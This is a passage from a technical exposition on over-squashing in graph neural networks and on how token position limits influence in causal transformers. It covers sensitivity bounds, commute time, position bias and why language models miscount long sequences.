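Topping and colleagues use a number called curvature to measure how strongly an edge acts as a bridge. Curvature is positive when the neighbourhoods at the edge's two ends stay connected without the edge, and approaches −2 for an extreme bridge. The bridge between two groups of ten nodes has a curvature of −1.6. Topping and colleagues prove that strongly negative curvature implies low average sensitivity across the edge for many nodes two steps apart. Their theorem is more useful for identifying bad edges than for measuring their effect. For two groups of 100 nodes, it gives an upper bound of 0.45 on the average sensitivity, while the matrix power gives about 0.0001.

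### Width, depth and topology

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended the bound to vectors with $p$ entries and to networks with more layers than the distance requires. For $m$ layers, it becomes

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le (c\,w\,p)^m\,(S^m)_{vu},$$

where $c$ limits the slope of the activation function, $w$ is the largest entry in any weight matrix, and $S$ combines the graph matrix with each node's connection to itself.

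Wider vectors raise this limit. A higher limit doesn't guarantee higher sensitivity, but in experiments wider networks passed a label correctly over longer distances. However, increasing $p$ or $w$ raises the limit for every pair of nodes, including pairs that have nothing useful to exchange, which may lead to overfitting.

Adding layers generally doesn't solve the problem. When the number of layers is close to the distance between two nodes, one node's sensitivity to the other can fall exponentially with that distance. With many more layers, the gradients used in training can shrink towards zero. Di Giovanni and colleagues say a moderate number of extra layers might help, but conjecture that beyond some distance no number of layers is enough.

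The shape of the graph matters most in their analysis. They trained networks to pass a label between two nodes on a ring, on a ring with extra crossing edges, and on a graph called CliquePath. At ten steps, the graph's part of the bound is 0.0020 for the ring, 0.026 for the crossed ring and 0.00014 for CliquePath. The networks' performance followed the order of these values, from best on the crossed ring to worst on CliquePath. At some distances, the same type of network solved the task perfectly on some graphs but failed on others, so depth alone can't explain the failures.

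Di Giovanni and colleagues use commute time to describe connections in the whole graph. The commute time between two nodes is the average number of steps a walker takes to get from one to the other and back, moving to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. In the example with two groups of ten and one bridge, it is about 36 steps for two ordinary nodes in the same group and 255 for two in different groups, because the walker rarely finds the bridge.

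Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that two nodes communicate poorly when the commute time between them is high. They compare how strongly a node's final vector depends on its own earlier vectors and on those of another node. Summed over all layers, the difference is roughly proportional to the commute time, and adding layers doesn't remove it. The result holds on average, under simplifying assumptions about the activation function, and only for networks that weight messages by a fixed rule. Attention could discard irrelevant messages, but it could also discard useful ones, and GAT, which uses attention, still failed on the label-passing tasks.

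A common remedy is graph rewiring, which changes the edges over which the network passes messages. Adding an edge between an ordinary node in one group of ten and an ordinary node in the other reduces their commute time from 255 to 107. Some methods add shortcuts between distant nodes, while others strengthen the connections between weakly linked parts of the graph. Alon and Yahav's fully connected layer is an extreme case. Adding edges increases computation and mixes distant information with local information. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* notes that practitioners almost never compute the derivative bounds and instead use measures that take less computation, such as commute time. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) uses effective resistance, which is commute time divided by twice the number of edges.

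### The link to vanishing gradients

The same repeated multiplication causes trouble in recurrent networks, where each state $h_t$ depends on the one before it. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}.$$

If every factor has size 0.9, the product after 100 steps is at most 0.00003. The result is the vanishing gradient problem, in which the final state hardly responds to the early input and training gets almost no signal about how to use it.

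*On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (Arroyo, Gravina et al., 2025) treats a recurrent network as a special graph network whose steps form a chain. In both kinds of network, each update can shrink the signal. Graph networks usually also scale messages down according to the number of neighbours, so some patterns of values across the graph shrink at every layer even if the learned weights preserve their size. A pattern that halves at each layer falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after ten layers.

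Arroyo and colleagues therefore disagree with Di Giovanni and colleagues, who advise against compensating for poor connections with larger weights or vectors. Arroyo and colleagues argue that rewiring is not enough if the remaining layers still weaken the signal. Their network combines links to more distant nodes with a memory term that carries each node's previous vector forward almost unchanged.

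The results on two peptide datasets support these claims only in part. Removing the setting that preserves distant signals lowered the network's average precision in predicting peptide function from 72.1 to 61.4. But it also reduced the error in predicting structural properties from 27.0 to 25.8.

### The dispute over the term

Alon and Yahav were concerned with too much information in one vector, while Topping and colleagues were concerned with low derivatives and narrow connections in the graph. In *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) propose dropping the term over-squashing because these problems can occur separately. They distinguish topological bottlenecks, which are narrow connections in the graph, from computational bottlenecks, which arise when too many messages feed into one node's vector.

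In a large square grid, for example, no single edge is a bridge, but 1,024 different five-step routes lead to each node. Only 60 other nodes lie within five steps, so many of the messages repeat the same information. A node with thousands of neighbours can have a computational bottleneck after just one layer. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica point out that rewiring can relieve a topological bottleneck but worsen the computational one, because every added edge brings more messages.

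*gLSTM* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of over-squashing. In capacity over-squashing, a vector can't store all the information the task requires. In sensitivity over-squashing, the output barely responds to an input. The paper notes that passing one label around a ring tests only sensitivity, since the other nodes contain no information. Tree matching tests both at once, because a deeper tree has more leaves and more layers. The small number of bits that tree matching needs at depths 4 and 5 fits this criticism.

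To test capacity alone, Blayney and colleagues connected a central node directly to a varying number of neighbours, each with a key and a value. A query naming one key reaches the central node only in the second layer, so the node must already have stored all the pairs, though no signal has crossed more than two edges. The researchers report that capacity can run out in this task without a loss of sensitivity. Extra edges don't solve this problem, but their remedy, gLSTM, addresses it by giving each node a matrix in which to store pairs.

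Papers still define over-squashing in different ways. In 2026, the survey *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* defined it as a rapid loss of influence with distance, while *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* described it as signals having to pass through narrow channels. Barbero and colleagues' bound for transformers concerns sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how much information a final vector can store.

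Researchers also disagree about how much over-squashing matters in practice. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) report in *Position* that changes designed to reduce it brought no significant gains in their experiments on standard benchmarks. They suggest that the relevant information often lies only a few steps away. When it does, low sensitivity to distant nodes may even help by keeping irrelevant information out, as Di Giovanni and colleagues also acknowledge.

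## How a token's position limits its influence on the final vector

The sensitivity bound for graph networks adds up the routes from one node to another. Barbero and colleagues derive a similar bound for causal transformers, which adds up the causal paths from an input token to the last position. Early tokens have more of these paths than late ones. Barbero and colleagues conclude that a token's position affects how much of its information reaches the final vector, which they use to explain why language models retrieve some parts of a prompt better than others.

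### The bound

The first step is to bound how far a small change in the vector at position $i$ can move the vector at position $j$ within one layer. To simplify, Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, although a change in the input would alter them. They treat each normalisation as division by a constant ($\beta_1$ before attention, $\beta_2$ before the MLP and $\beta_3$ after the last layer). Their notation omits the value and output matrices.

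Attention passes on the change at position $i$ multiplied by $\alpha_{ji}/\beta_1$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same position, the residual connection adds the whole change once more. The MLP step can then enlarge the result by at most a factor of $1 + \sigma/\beta_2$, where $\sigma$ is the most by which an MLP can stretch a small change. Hence

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial x_i^{(\ell)}}\right\rVert \le \Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{\beta_2}\Big)\,\bar\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell)},$$

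where $\bar\alpha_{ji} = \alpha_{ji}/\beta_1$ for $i < j$ and $\bar\alpha_{jj} = \alpha_{jj}/\beta_1 + 1$. The causal mask makes the derivative zero for $i > j$.

For a network with $L$ layers, the chain rule multiplies these factors along each path and adds up the paths:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C \sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le n} \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{n k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_2k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(0)}_{k_1 i}, \qquad C=\frac{1}{\beta_3}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{\beta_2}\Big)^{L}.$$

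Each choice of intermediate positions $k_1$ to $k_{L-1}$ defines one causal path. Barbero and colleagues place the constants slightly differently in the theorem and its proof. The form here follows the proof.

### Counting the paths and weighting them

With five tokens and three layers, information from token 4 can move to position 5 in the first, second or third layer, so token 4 has three paths to that position. Token 5 has only one path, which stays at position 5, while token 1 has 15. In general, with $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, token $i$ has $\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$ paths to position $n$.

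Each path contributes a product of attention weights, so a token can have many paths and still have little influence. In a 24-layer network with a 1,000-token prompt, the first token has about $5 \times 10^{46}$ paths, but without residual connections, the products for all paths from all tokens sum to 1.

Uniform attention makes the influences easy to calculate. Position $k$ then gives a weight of $1/k$ to itself and to each earlier position. After one layer, each of the five tokens has an influence of 0.2 on position 5, so position makes no difference. In two layers without residual connections, a path from token 1 can pass through any of the five positions, which gives it an influence of

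$$\tfrac15\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15\big) \approx 0.457.$$

The only path from token 5 contributes $\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac15 = 0.04$.

Residual connections change these influences. The last column of the table shows the influences when each layer gives half the weight to the residual connection and half to attention, so that they again sum to 1.

| Token | Causal paths in three layers | Influence after two layers, attention only | Influence after two layers, with residual connections |
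|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.457 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.257 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.090 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.360 |

The last token now has the largest influence, although it still has only one path. Barbero and colleagues point out that attention preserves the last token only if position $n$ gives itself a large weight in every layer. But the residual connection, which contributes the extra 1 in $\bar\alpha_{nn}$, carries the token along even if that weight is tiny. Tokens near the start of the prompt therefore gain influence from having more paths, the last token gains it from the residual connection, and token 4 benefits least from either.

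### Very deep networks

Proposition B.8 of Barbero and colleagues lets the number of layers grow without limit while the prompt stays the same. It assumes that all layers have the same attention weights and that every position after the first attends to at least two tokens. It also sets $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \sigma = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 4^L$. The bound for token $i$ then becomes entry $(n,i)$ of the matrix

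$$\Big[\tfrac12\,(I + A)\Big]^L,$$

where $A$ contains the attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. For uniform attention and $L = 2$, this gives the last column of the table.

The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. The first is 1, because token 1 can attend only to itself, and all the others are below 1. As $L$ grows, the contributions of the other eigenvalues shrink to zero, so in the limit the first column contains only ones and all other entries are zero.

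The reason becomes clearer if one follows a path backwards from the last position, with the weights as probabilities. In each layer, the walk stays where it is or moves to an earlier position. Once it reaches token 1, it can't leave. In the five-token example, token 1 has an influence of 0.85 after 10 layers and 0.996 after 24. Longer prompts need more layers. With uniform attention and half the weight on the residual connection, the walk takes

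$$2\Big(1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big)$$

layers on average to reach token 1, about 17 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 31 for a million.

The assumption that $\beta_3 = 4^L$ is unusual because it makes the last normalisation shrink vectors by a factor that depends on the network's depth, about $10^{19}$ for 32 layers. With a fixed $\beta_3$, the bound for every token in the five-token example would grow with depth. The last token's bound, for instance, would grow as $2.4^L$, and only its ratio to the first token's bound would go to zero.

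The proof also doesn't fully establish the proposition, which states that the derivative is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others. The proof gives only upper bounds. A bound of 0 is enough for the other tokens, but a bound of 1 shows only that the derivative for the first token is at most 1, so the final vector could be insensitive to that token as well. Many models begin every prompt with the same start token, so a final vector that depended only on the first token would be the same for every prompt. Barbero and colleagues call the result a limiting case and say that many mechanisms prevent it in practice.

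Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a related result that allows attention weights to differ between layers. They consider attention without residual connections or MLPs, and assume limits on the size of the learned matrices. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so the backward walk has a chance of reaching token 1 at each layer, and the cumulative weight on token 1 tends to 1 as layers are added. A sliding window, which lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, slows this but doesn't prevent it, because the walk can still reach token 1 in several moves.

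With residual connections, the outcome depends on how strongly the layers mix information between positions. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) give attention a weight of $\lambda_t$ in layer $t$ and the residual connection a weight of $1 - \lambda_t$. If the attention weights add up to infinity over infinitely many layers, as they do when each is 1/2, all influence ends up with token 1. If their sum is finite, as with weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the last position keeps some influence of its own. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem can't be used to determine which case describes them.

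These results all concern a prompt of fixed length in ever deeper networks, where extra layers concentrate influence on the first token. Representational collapse concerns two prompts that grow longer while the network's depth stays fixed. The extra tokens dilute the first token's influence, so even that token can lose its effect on the final vector. With two layers of uniform attention and no residual connections, for example, its influence falls from 0.457 for 5 tokens to 0.052 for 100 and 0.0075 for 1,000.

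### What the bound leaves out

A token with a high bound can still have a low sensitivity. The bound adds up the sizes of the contributions from different paths, but the contributions can cancel. If one path moves an entry of the final vector by 0.5 and another moves it by −0.5, the sizes add up to 1 but the entry stays the same. A higher bound for token 1 than for token 4 therefore doesn't prove that the final vector is more sensitive to token 1. The constant $C$ also makes the bound very loose. If $1 + \sigma/\beta_2$ is 2, this factor alone multiplies the bound by about 4 billion over 32 layers.

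Treating the attention weights as fixed causes a more serious problem, because the true sensitivity can then exceed the bound. Suppose a position attends equally to two tokens with values 0 and 10, so its output is 5. Raising the second token's value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05, but raising its attention score by 0.1 increases its weight from 0.5 to about 0.525 and raises the output by about 0.25. Barbero and colleagues say that one could include changes in the weights, but that the result would be much more complicated.

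Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, work out the missing terms for a single attention layer. Let $h_i$ be the attention output at position $i$. For another position $j$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij}\left(W_V + \frac{(v_j - h_i)\, q_i^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the value term, the only one that Barbero and colleagues' bound covers. The second, the key term, describes how a change in $x_j$ alters the attention that token $j$ receives. It is large if the token's value differs greatly from the current output. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_{ij}$, so dispersion weakens both.

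Changing $x_i$ also changes the query at position $i$, which redistributes attention among all visible tokens. This query term can be large even if position $i$ gives itself almost no weight. In a deep network, an early token can change the vector at the last position in one layer and so change that position's query in the next. The words of a question probably have much of their effect by determining which other tokens the last position attends to. The bound doesn't include this influence.

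Hankemeier and Schilling apply their work to traffic forecasting, using attention without a causal mask. They find that each time step is biased towards itself rather than the first step, which is consistent with the view that the mask gives early tokens their advantage.

Derivatives also describe only small changes, whereas two prompts differ by whole tokens. If a token has an attention weight of 0.001, a small change to its vector hardly affects the output. But if a different token there has an attention score 10 points higher, it gets a weight of about 0.96. Low sensitivity to an irrelevant word therefore doesn't mean that a relevant word at that position would have little effect.

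### Influence in untrained and trained models

Before training, the key and query terms matter little, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so each position attends almost evenly to all visible tokens. Chowdhury derives a formula for long prompts under uniform attention. Let $u$ be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, its influence relative to an even share is

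$$\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1u\Big)^{L-1}.$$

With one layer, every token has an even share of the influence on the final vector. With two layers, a token a tenth of the way into the prompt has 2.3 times an even share, and a token in the middle has 0.69 times that share.

To test the theory, Chowdhury used derivatives to measure each token's influence in a randomly initialized Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on 2,048-token inputs. Influence was high at the start and at the last token, and low in between. The rank correlation between measured and predicted influence was 0.99. Removing the rotary position encoding (RoPE) left the profile nearly unchanged, so RoPE doesn't cause the U-shape in the untrained model.

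Chowdhury overstates the effect in describing the middle of the prompt as a "factorial dead zone" of order $1/(L-1)!$, or about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. That factor applies only to paths that take an attention step in every layer, and residual connections allow paths with fewer steps. If attention and the residual connection contribute equally, Chowdhury's full formula gives a token in the middle about 0.0001 of the influence it would have if influence were spread evenly across tokens. This is still very little, but the figure depends strongly on how much each contributes.

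The trained model kept the U-shape and added sharp local peaks. Chowdhury averaged the derivatives over 200 sequences, each made up of 300-token extracts from unrelated documents. The peaks appeared where one extract ended and the next began, and the untrained model showed no such peaks. Training had evidently made influence depend on content as well as position.

Herasimchyk and colleagues studied ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens, they measured how strongly the probability of the predicted next token depends on each input vector. They differentiated through the whole network, so their derivatives include the key and query terms. The profiles they show for Falcon-RW-7B and Qwen3-8B are U-shaped.

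Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared the measured profiles with three predictions based on sums over paths. The distance between two profiles is how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, and it is expressed as a fraction of prompt length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean distance was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone and 0.60 when it gave attention and the residual connection equal shares. It fell to 0.09 when they estimated each layer's shares from the sizes of the vectors in the trained model.

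The first prediction places nearly all influence on token 1, so a distance of 0.62 means the measured influence is centred roughly 62% of the way through the prompt. Individual early tokens may have a large influence, but overall influence leans towards the later half. Uniform attention is a poor assumption for a similar reason, since it would also concentrate influence on token 1. With 256 tokens, the backward walk would reach token 1 after about 14 layers on average, and these models have 28 to 80 layers.

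The close match at 0.09 shows that a sum over paths with realistic weights can describe average influence well. It doesn't show that architecture alone determines the profile, because the shares come from trained models. For the models with rotary encoding, the prediction also uses averages of their learned attention. The evidence that architecture determines the profile is stronger for the models with ALiBi's distance penalty, because Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from those models' scores and still got distances between 0.02 and 0.15.

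Evidence from text embeddings is less direct. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares using the final vector to represent a text with using the mean of the vectors at all positions. In models without special training, the mean works far better for search. With Mistral-7B on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, the mean scored 42.1 out of 100, against 0.35 for the final vector. On a sentence similarity task, the final vector also performed much worse as texts grew longer.

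Ding and colleagues explain this with a version of the path bound in which the mean is less prone to over-squashing. But averaging favours early tokens even more, because they influence every later position. In the five-token example with residual connections, averaging raises the first token's influence from 0.214 to 0.445 and lowers the last token's from 0.360 to 0.072. A more likely reason for the poor scores is that training prepares the final vector to predict the next word rather than to summarise a text.

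### Retrieval from the start, middle and end of a prompt

Language models often find information more reliably near the start or end of a long prompt than in the middle. In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved the relevant document to different places in a prompt and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude did worst when it was in the middle. Chowdhury credits them with the first formal description of this U-shaped pattern.

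Barbero and colleagues explain the start of the curve by the larger number of paths from early tokens to the final vector, and the end by a preference for recent text, which models probably learn because recent words usually help most in predicting the next one. Only the first explanation comes from the theorem. If the number of paths were all that mattered, the end of the prompt would be the worst place for information, but it is one of the best.

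Even without training, residual connections give the end of the prompt some advantage, as the five-token example and Chowdhury's measurements show. In the simplest calculation, though, only the last token gets this advantage. In a real prompt, that token is usually part of the question or the formatting, so its advantage can't explain why a model finds a document that ends a few hundred tokens earlier. For the model to find that document, attention has to favour a wider range of recent tokens.

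Positional encodings can create such a preference. Wu and colleagues analyse a penalty of $m$ points per token of distance, as in ALiBi. Every path from a token $d$ steps back then carries a factor of about $e^{-md}$, whatever its intermediate stops, because the distances of its steps always add up to $d$. The number of paths still grows with $d$. For a network of $t+1$ layers, the product of the two is greatest at

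$$d^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}.$$

With 25 layers and $m = 0.8$, influence peaks about 20 tokens back. With $m = 0.01$, it peaks about 2,400 tokens back, so in a shorter prompt the first token has the most influence. More layers move the peak towards the start, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. The formula gives a single peak, not a U-shape. Wu and colleagues find a similar trade-off for rotary encoding if the model relies on slowly rotating pairs, but with a much weaker preference for recent tokens.

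Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that training data also matter. They trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query item, whose label the network had to find. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position during training, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the answer was always at the start or the end during training and the network had a positional encoding. With a causal mask but no positional encoding, the network learned to favour the start but not the end. Wu and colleagues leave open whether natural language, where important information often comes first or last, has the same effect on large models.

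*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) proposes another reason why middle tokens have weak influence. It separates the direct attention between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens between them, which it calls the runway. Middle tokens lie on the runways of many pairs and may lose some of their own information while passing on information from other tokens. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the paper's sensitivity bound, which uses the same sum over paths and includes no limit on how much a vector can store.

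The link between influence and retrieval has not yet been established. Chowdhury says that the size of the derivative doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Averaging over many texts measures how much a position matters in general, but retrieval depends on whether attention can pick out one relevant passage. A better test would place the same passage at different positions in a prompt and record both the model's sensitivity to it and the accuracy of the answer. The path bound is a plausible explanation for an advantage at the start of a prompt, but it doesn't establish the cause of the U-shaped retrieval curve.

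### The causal graph compared with other graphs

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* includes a version of the graph bound, due to Black and colleagues, that adds up routes of every length up to the number of layers. It is especially close to the transformer bound, because residual connections let a path take fewer attention steps than there are layers. If all layers have the same attention matrix $A$,

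$$(I+A)^L = \sum_{r=0}^{L} \binom{L}{r} A^r.$$

With full attention, every token in the causal graph has a direct edge to the last position, so its information can arrive in a single layer. The graph therefore lacks the long distances and narrow bridges that cause trouble in graph networks. The difficulty is that the last position has to divide its attention among all the tokens. Adding edges, a common remedy in graph networks, can't help because the graph already has every edge the causal mask allows. Lee and Clark's runway-aware rewiring therefore changes the weights of existing edges.

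Commute time, which Di Giovanni and colleagues use to identify pairs of nodes that communicate poorly, isn't useful for causal transformers because their graph is directed. A random walker who follows attention backwards can get from position 5 to token 1 but can never return, so the commute time is infinite. If the directions are ignored, every token has an edge to every other, and with equal weights the commute time between any two of $n$ tokens is $2(n-1)$ steps, which doesn't distinguish the first token from the last. The one-way travel time does depend on position. With uniform attention and no residual connections, a walker takes 3.1 steps on average to reach token 1 from position 5, and 8.5 steps from position 1,000.

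## Counting: what the theory predicts and what models do

Barbero and colleagues' strongest practical conclusion is that a model must get some counting questions wrong once the prompt is long enough. Language models miscounted in 2024 and still do in 2026. But they also miscount lists of ten or eleven items, which are far too short for the theory to apply, so representational collapse can't be the only cause.

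### Why an average hides the count

An attention head returns an average, which stays the same when the number of every kind of item doubles. Barbero and colleagues show that a transformer with neither a positional encoding nor a causal mask therefore can't tell "10" from "1100", although "1100" contains twice as many ones.

Suppose a string has $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones, and some position gives every zero the score $s_0$ and every one the score $s_1$. Together, the ones get the weight

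$$\frac{n_1 e^{s_1}}{n_0 e^{s_0} + n_1 e^{s_1}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n_0/n_1)\,e^{s_0 - s_1}}.$$

The numbers of 0s and 1s affect attention only through their ratio. If the attention score of a 1 is one point higher than that of a 0, the 1s get 73% of the weight in both strings. Each 1 therefore receives the same update in both strings, and so does each 0. The same argument applies in each later layer.

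The proposition doesn't describe actual decoder-only models, because they always have a causal mask. It also requires the two complete inputs to contain all tokens in the same proportions, which is no longer true once a single start token is added to each. With equal attention scores, the start token gets a third of the weight in front of "10" but a fifth in front of "1100".

According to Barbero and colleagues, the causal mask and positional encodings create a separate difficulty by making the vectors depend on the order of the digits, even though the number of ones doesn't. A model has to learn, for instance, that about $10^{29}$ arrangements of 50 ones and 50 zeros have the same answer. This may make counting harder to learn, but it can't explain errors on a string of only ones, which has just one arrangement.

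### Reading the count from one marked token

The start token also gives the model a way to count. If a head scores all $n$ tokens equally, and the start token has value 1 while all other tokens have value 0, the head outputs exactly $1/n$. Later layers can compute $n$ from this and subtract the number of tokens that don't belong to the string.

Precision limits this method. One more token changes the output from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$, a relative change of about one part in $n$. Adjacent bf16 numbers differ by between one part in 128 and one part in 256, so neighbouring counts should start to round to the same number between 128 and 256 tokens. By exact calculation, this first happens at 190 and 191 tokens. For every length from 997 to 1,004, $1/n$ rounds to the same number.

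In the earlier example, where the output was the share of ones, 44 and 45 ones were the first counts to merge, because bf16 numbers near 1 lie further apart. A trained model can use more than one number. Two heads that weight the start token slightly differently round at different lengths, so together they may separate counts that each of them merges. A real network could therefore stop distinguishing counts well before or after 190 tokens.

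### When a wrong count is unavoidable

The impossibility result follows from the collapse theorem for prompts that end in the token the model has to count. Once adding another copy of that token no longer changes the rounded final vector, the model gives the same answer with and without the extra copy, so at least one answer is wrong.

The corollary has the same conditions as the theorem. It also extends to prompts that share a fixed ending, which matters when a model writes its answer digit by digit. The answers 1,000 and 1,001 both begin with "100", so identical final vectors cause no error in the first three digits. The error comes at the last digit, where the answers differ but both prompts end in the "100" that the model has just written.

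The corollary gives no length at which errors begin, but collapse leads to testable predictions about them. A model should confuse neighbouring counts before distant ones, and identical items should be harder to count than varied ones. The final vector should also lack the exact count, so collapse cannot explain errors where the vector contains the count but the model fails to use it.

### Vector size and vocabulary

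In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) find an obstacle that depends on the number of different tokens. In their main task, a model has to count how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. For "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4.

The task is easy if the dimension $d$ of the token vectors is at least the vocabulary size $m$, because each token can then have its own entry. Uniform attention over the nine letters above gives $(4, 2, 2, 1)/9$, and an MLP given the length can compute the count for "a".

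If $m$ is larger than $d$, the token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. For example, the vectors for three tokens a, b and c in two dimensions can be 120 degrees apart. Each b or c then lowers the apparent number of a's by 0.5, so a sequence of four a's, two b's and two c's seems to contain only two a's. Yehudai and colleagues prove that once $m$ reaches $2d$, this method makes errors of order $\sqrt n$ on some sequences.

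Alternatively, the last position can attend only to tokens that match its own. Each of $c$ copies then gets a weight of $1/c$, and the model has to recover $c$ from this weight. Yehudai and colleagues state that an MLP needs a width proportional to $n$ to do this for all counts up to $n$. But if the result only has to round to the right whole number, a direct calculation shows that about $\sqrt n$ straight segments are enough, or about 32 for counts up to 1,000.

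A language model doesn't have to compute the number at all. It only has to give the right number token the highest score. If $x$ is the weight of one copy, the score

$$\frac{2x}{k} - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

for each possible answer $k$ is highest at $k = c$ when $x = 1/c$. But at a count of 100, the right answer leads its neighbour by only about $10^{-8}$, so the model would need enormous weights to make the choice clear.

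For networks of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues prove that some sequence of $N+1$ tokens produces an error of at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how much the value matrices and MLPs can amplify a difference, and $R$ limits the length of the input vectors. The bound is very weak for large models. With a vocabulary of 100,000, vectors of 4,096 entries, 32 layers, $H K_1 K_2 = 2$ and $R = 1$, it stays below zero until the sequence has about 3 trillion tokens.

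A related task is to state how often the most frequent token occurs. A one-layer model can solve it only if the product of $d$, the number of heads and the number of bits per entry grows with the smaller of $m$ and $n$. The proof uses two lists, neither of which repeats a token. The highest count across both lists is 2 if they share a token and 1 if they don't, so attention has to pass on enough information about the first list to detect any overlap. This argument doesn't apply to deeper networks, because the vectors at all positions can store intermediate results.

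In small transformers that Yehudai and colleagues trained from scratch, accuracy dropped when $m$ exceeded $d$. Gemini and Gemma models counted well when sequences used only two different tokens, and worse with a larger vocabulary, regardless of text length. Overlap between token vectors could explain this, but representational collapse predicts the opposite, since it is most severe when all items are the same.

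### Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 7B in 2024

Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up $1 + \dots + 1$, count the ones in a string of ones, count the ones in a random string with about 70% ones, and count how often a word such as "car" occurred in a sentence. One kind of prompt asked only for the answer, another asked the model to break the problem down, and a third added worked examples that split the sequence into groups of five.

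Performance fell quickly as the sequences got longer. The most common answer by far was 100, which suggested to Barbero and colleagues that the model was estimating the quantity instead of counting. Its errors on the sum and the string of ones were smaller when the true answer was near 100. The error was larger on random strings of length 100, which contain about 70 ones. Gemma 7B was less accurate than Gemini on the three tasks with reported results for both models.

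The preference for 100 is only weak evidence of collapse. If the final vector had lost only the difference between neighbouring counts, the model might answer 118 for 117, but that loss wouldn't explain an answer of 100. If the final vectors of all long strings had almost converged, that could explain why the model gives one default answer, but the theory wouldn't explain why the default is 100. The preference more likely comes from the training text, where round numbers are common.

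### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many times a letter occurred in sequences such as "a, a, a". They started with one item and added more until the model failed. They define a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates the range where its answers are mostly exact from the range where they are mostly wrong. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, was 627.

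This task is closest to counting ones in a string of ones, although the commas make two tokens alternate. GPT-5 had a capacity of 101, Claude Fable 5 of 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash of 352. The median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from 128,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Results for the same model can differ by 20 to 30% between tests, so small differences between models mean little.

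Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to about a tenth of the capacity. The collapse theorem does not predict such a sharp drop, but rounding could produce one if the final vectors converge smoothly until they become identical.

The wrong answers fit collapse less well. Collapse should make counts of 397 and 398 indistinguishable before counts of 300 and 400. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its capacity, yet when Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests with up to 479 items. Gemini reasons before it answers, however, so it may have made the errors of 100 in its written steps. Gemma 4 26B, which answered without reasoning first, was most often off by exactly ten.

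Models also struggled to count words in ordinary text. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that they could reliably count one word in a paragraph but did much worse when counting several words at once. In long paragraphs, they sometimes missed occurrences.

### How trained models represent a count

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a kind of counting that Claude 3.5 Haiku does well. To break lines in fixed-width text, the model must track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee and colleagues find that it adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curved surface with few dimensions. Attention heads then transform this surface to estimate how much room is left in the line.

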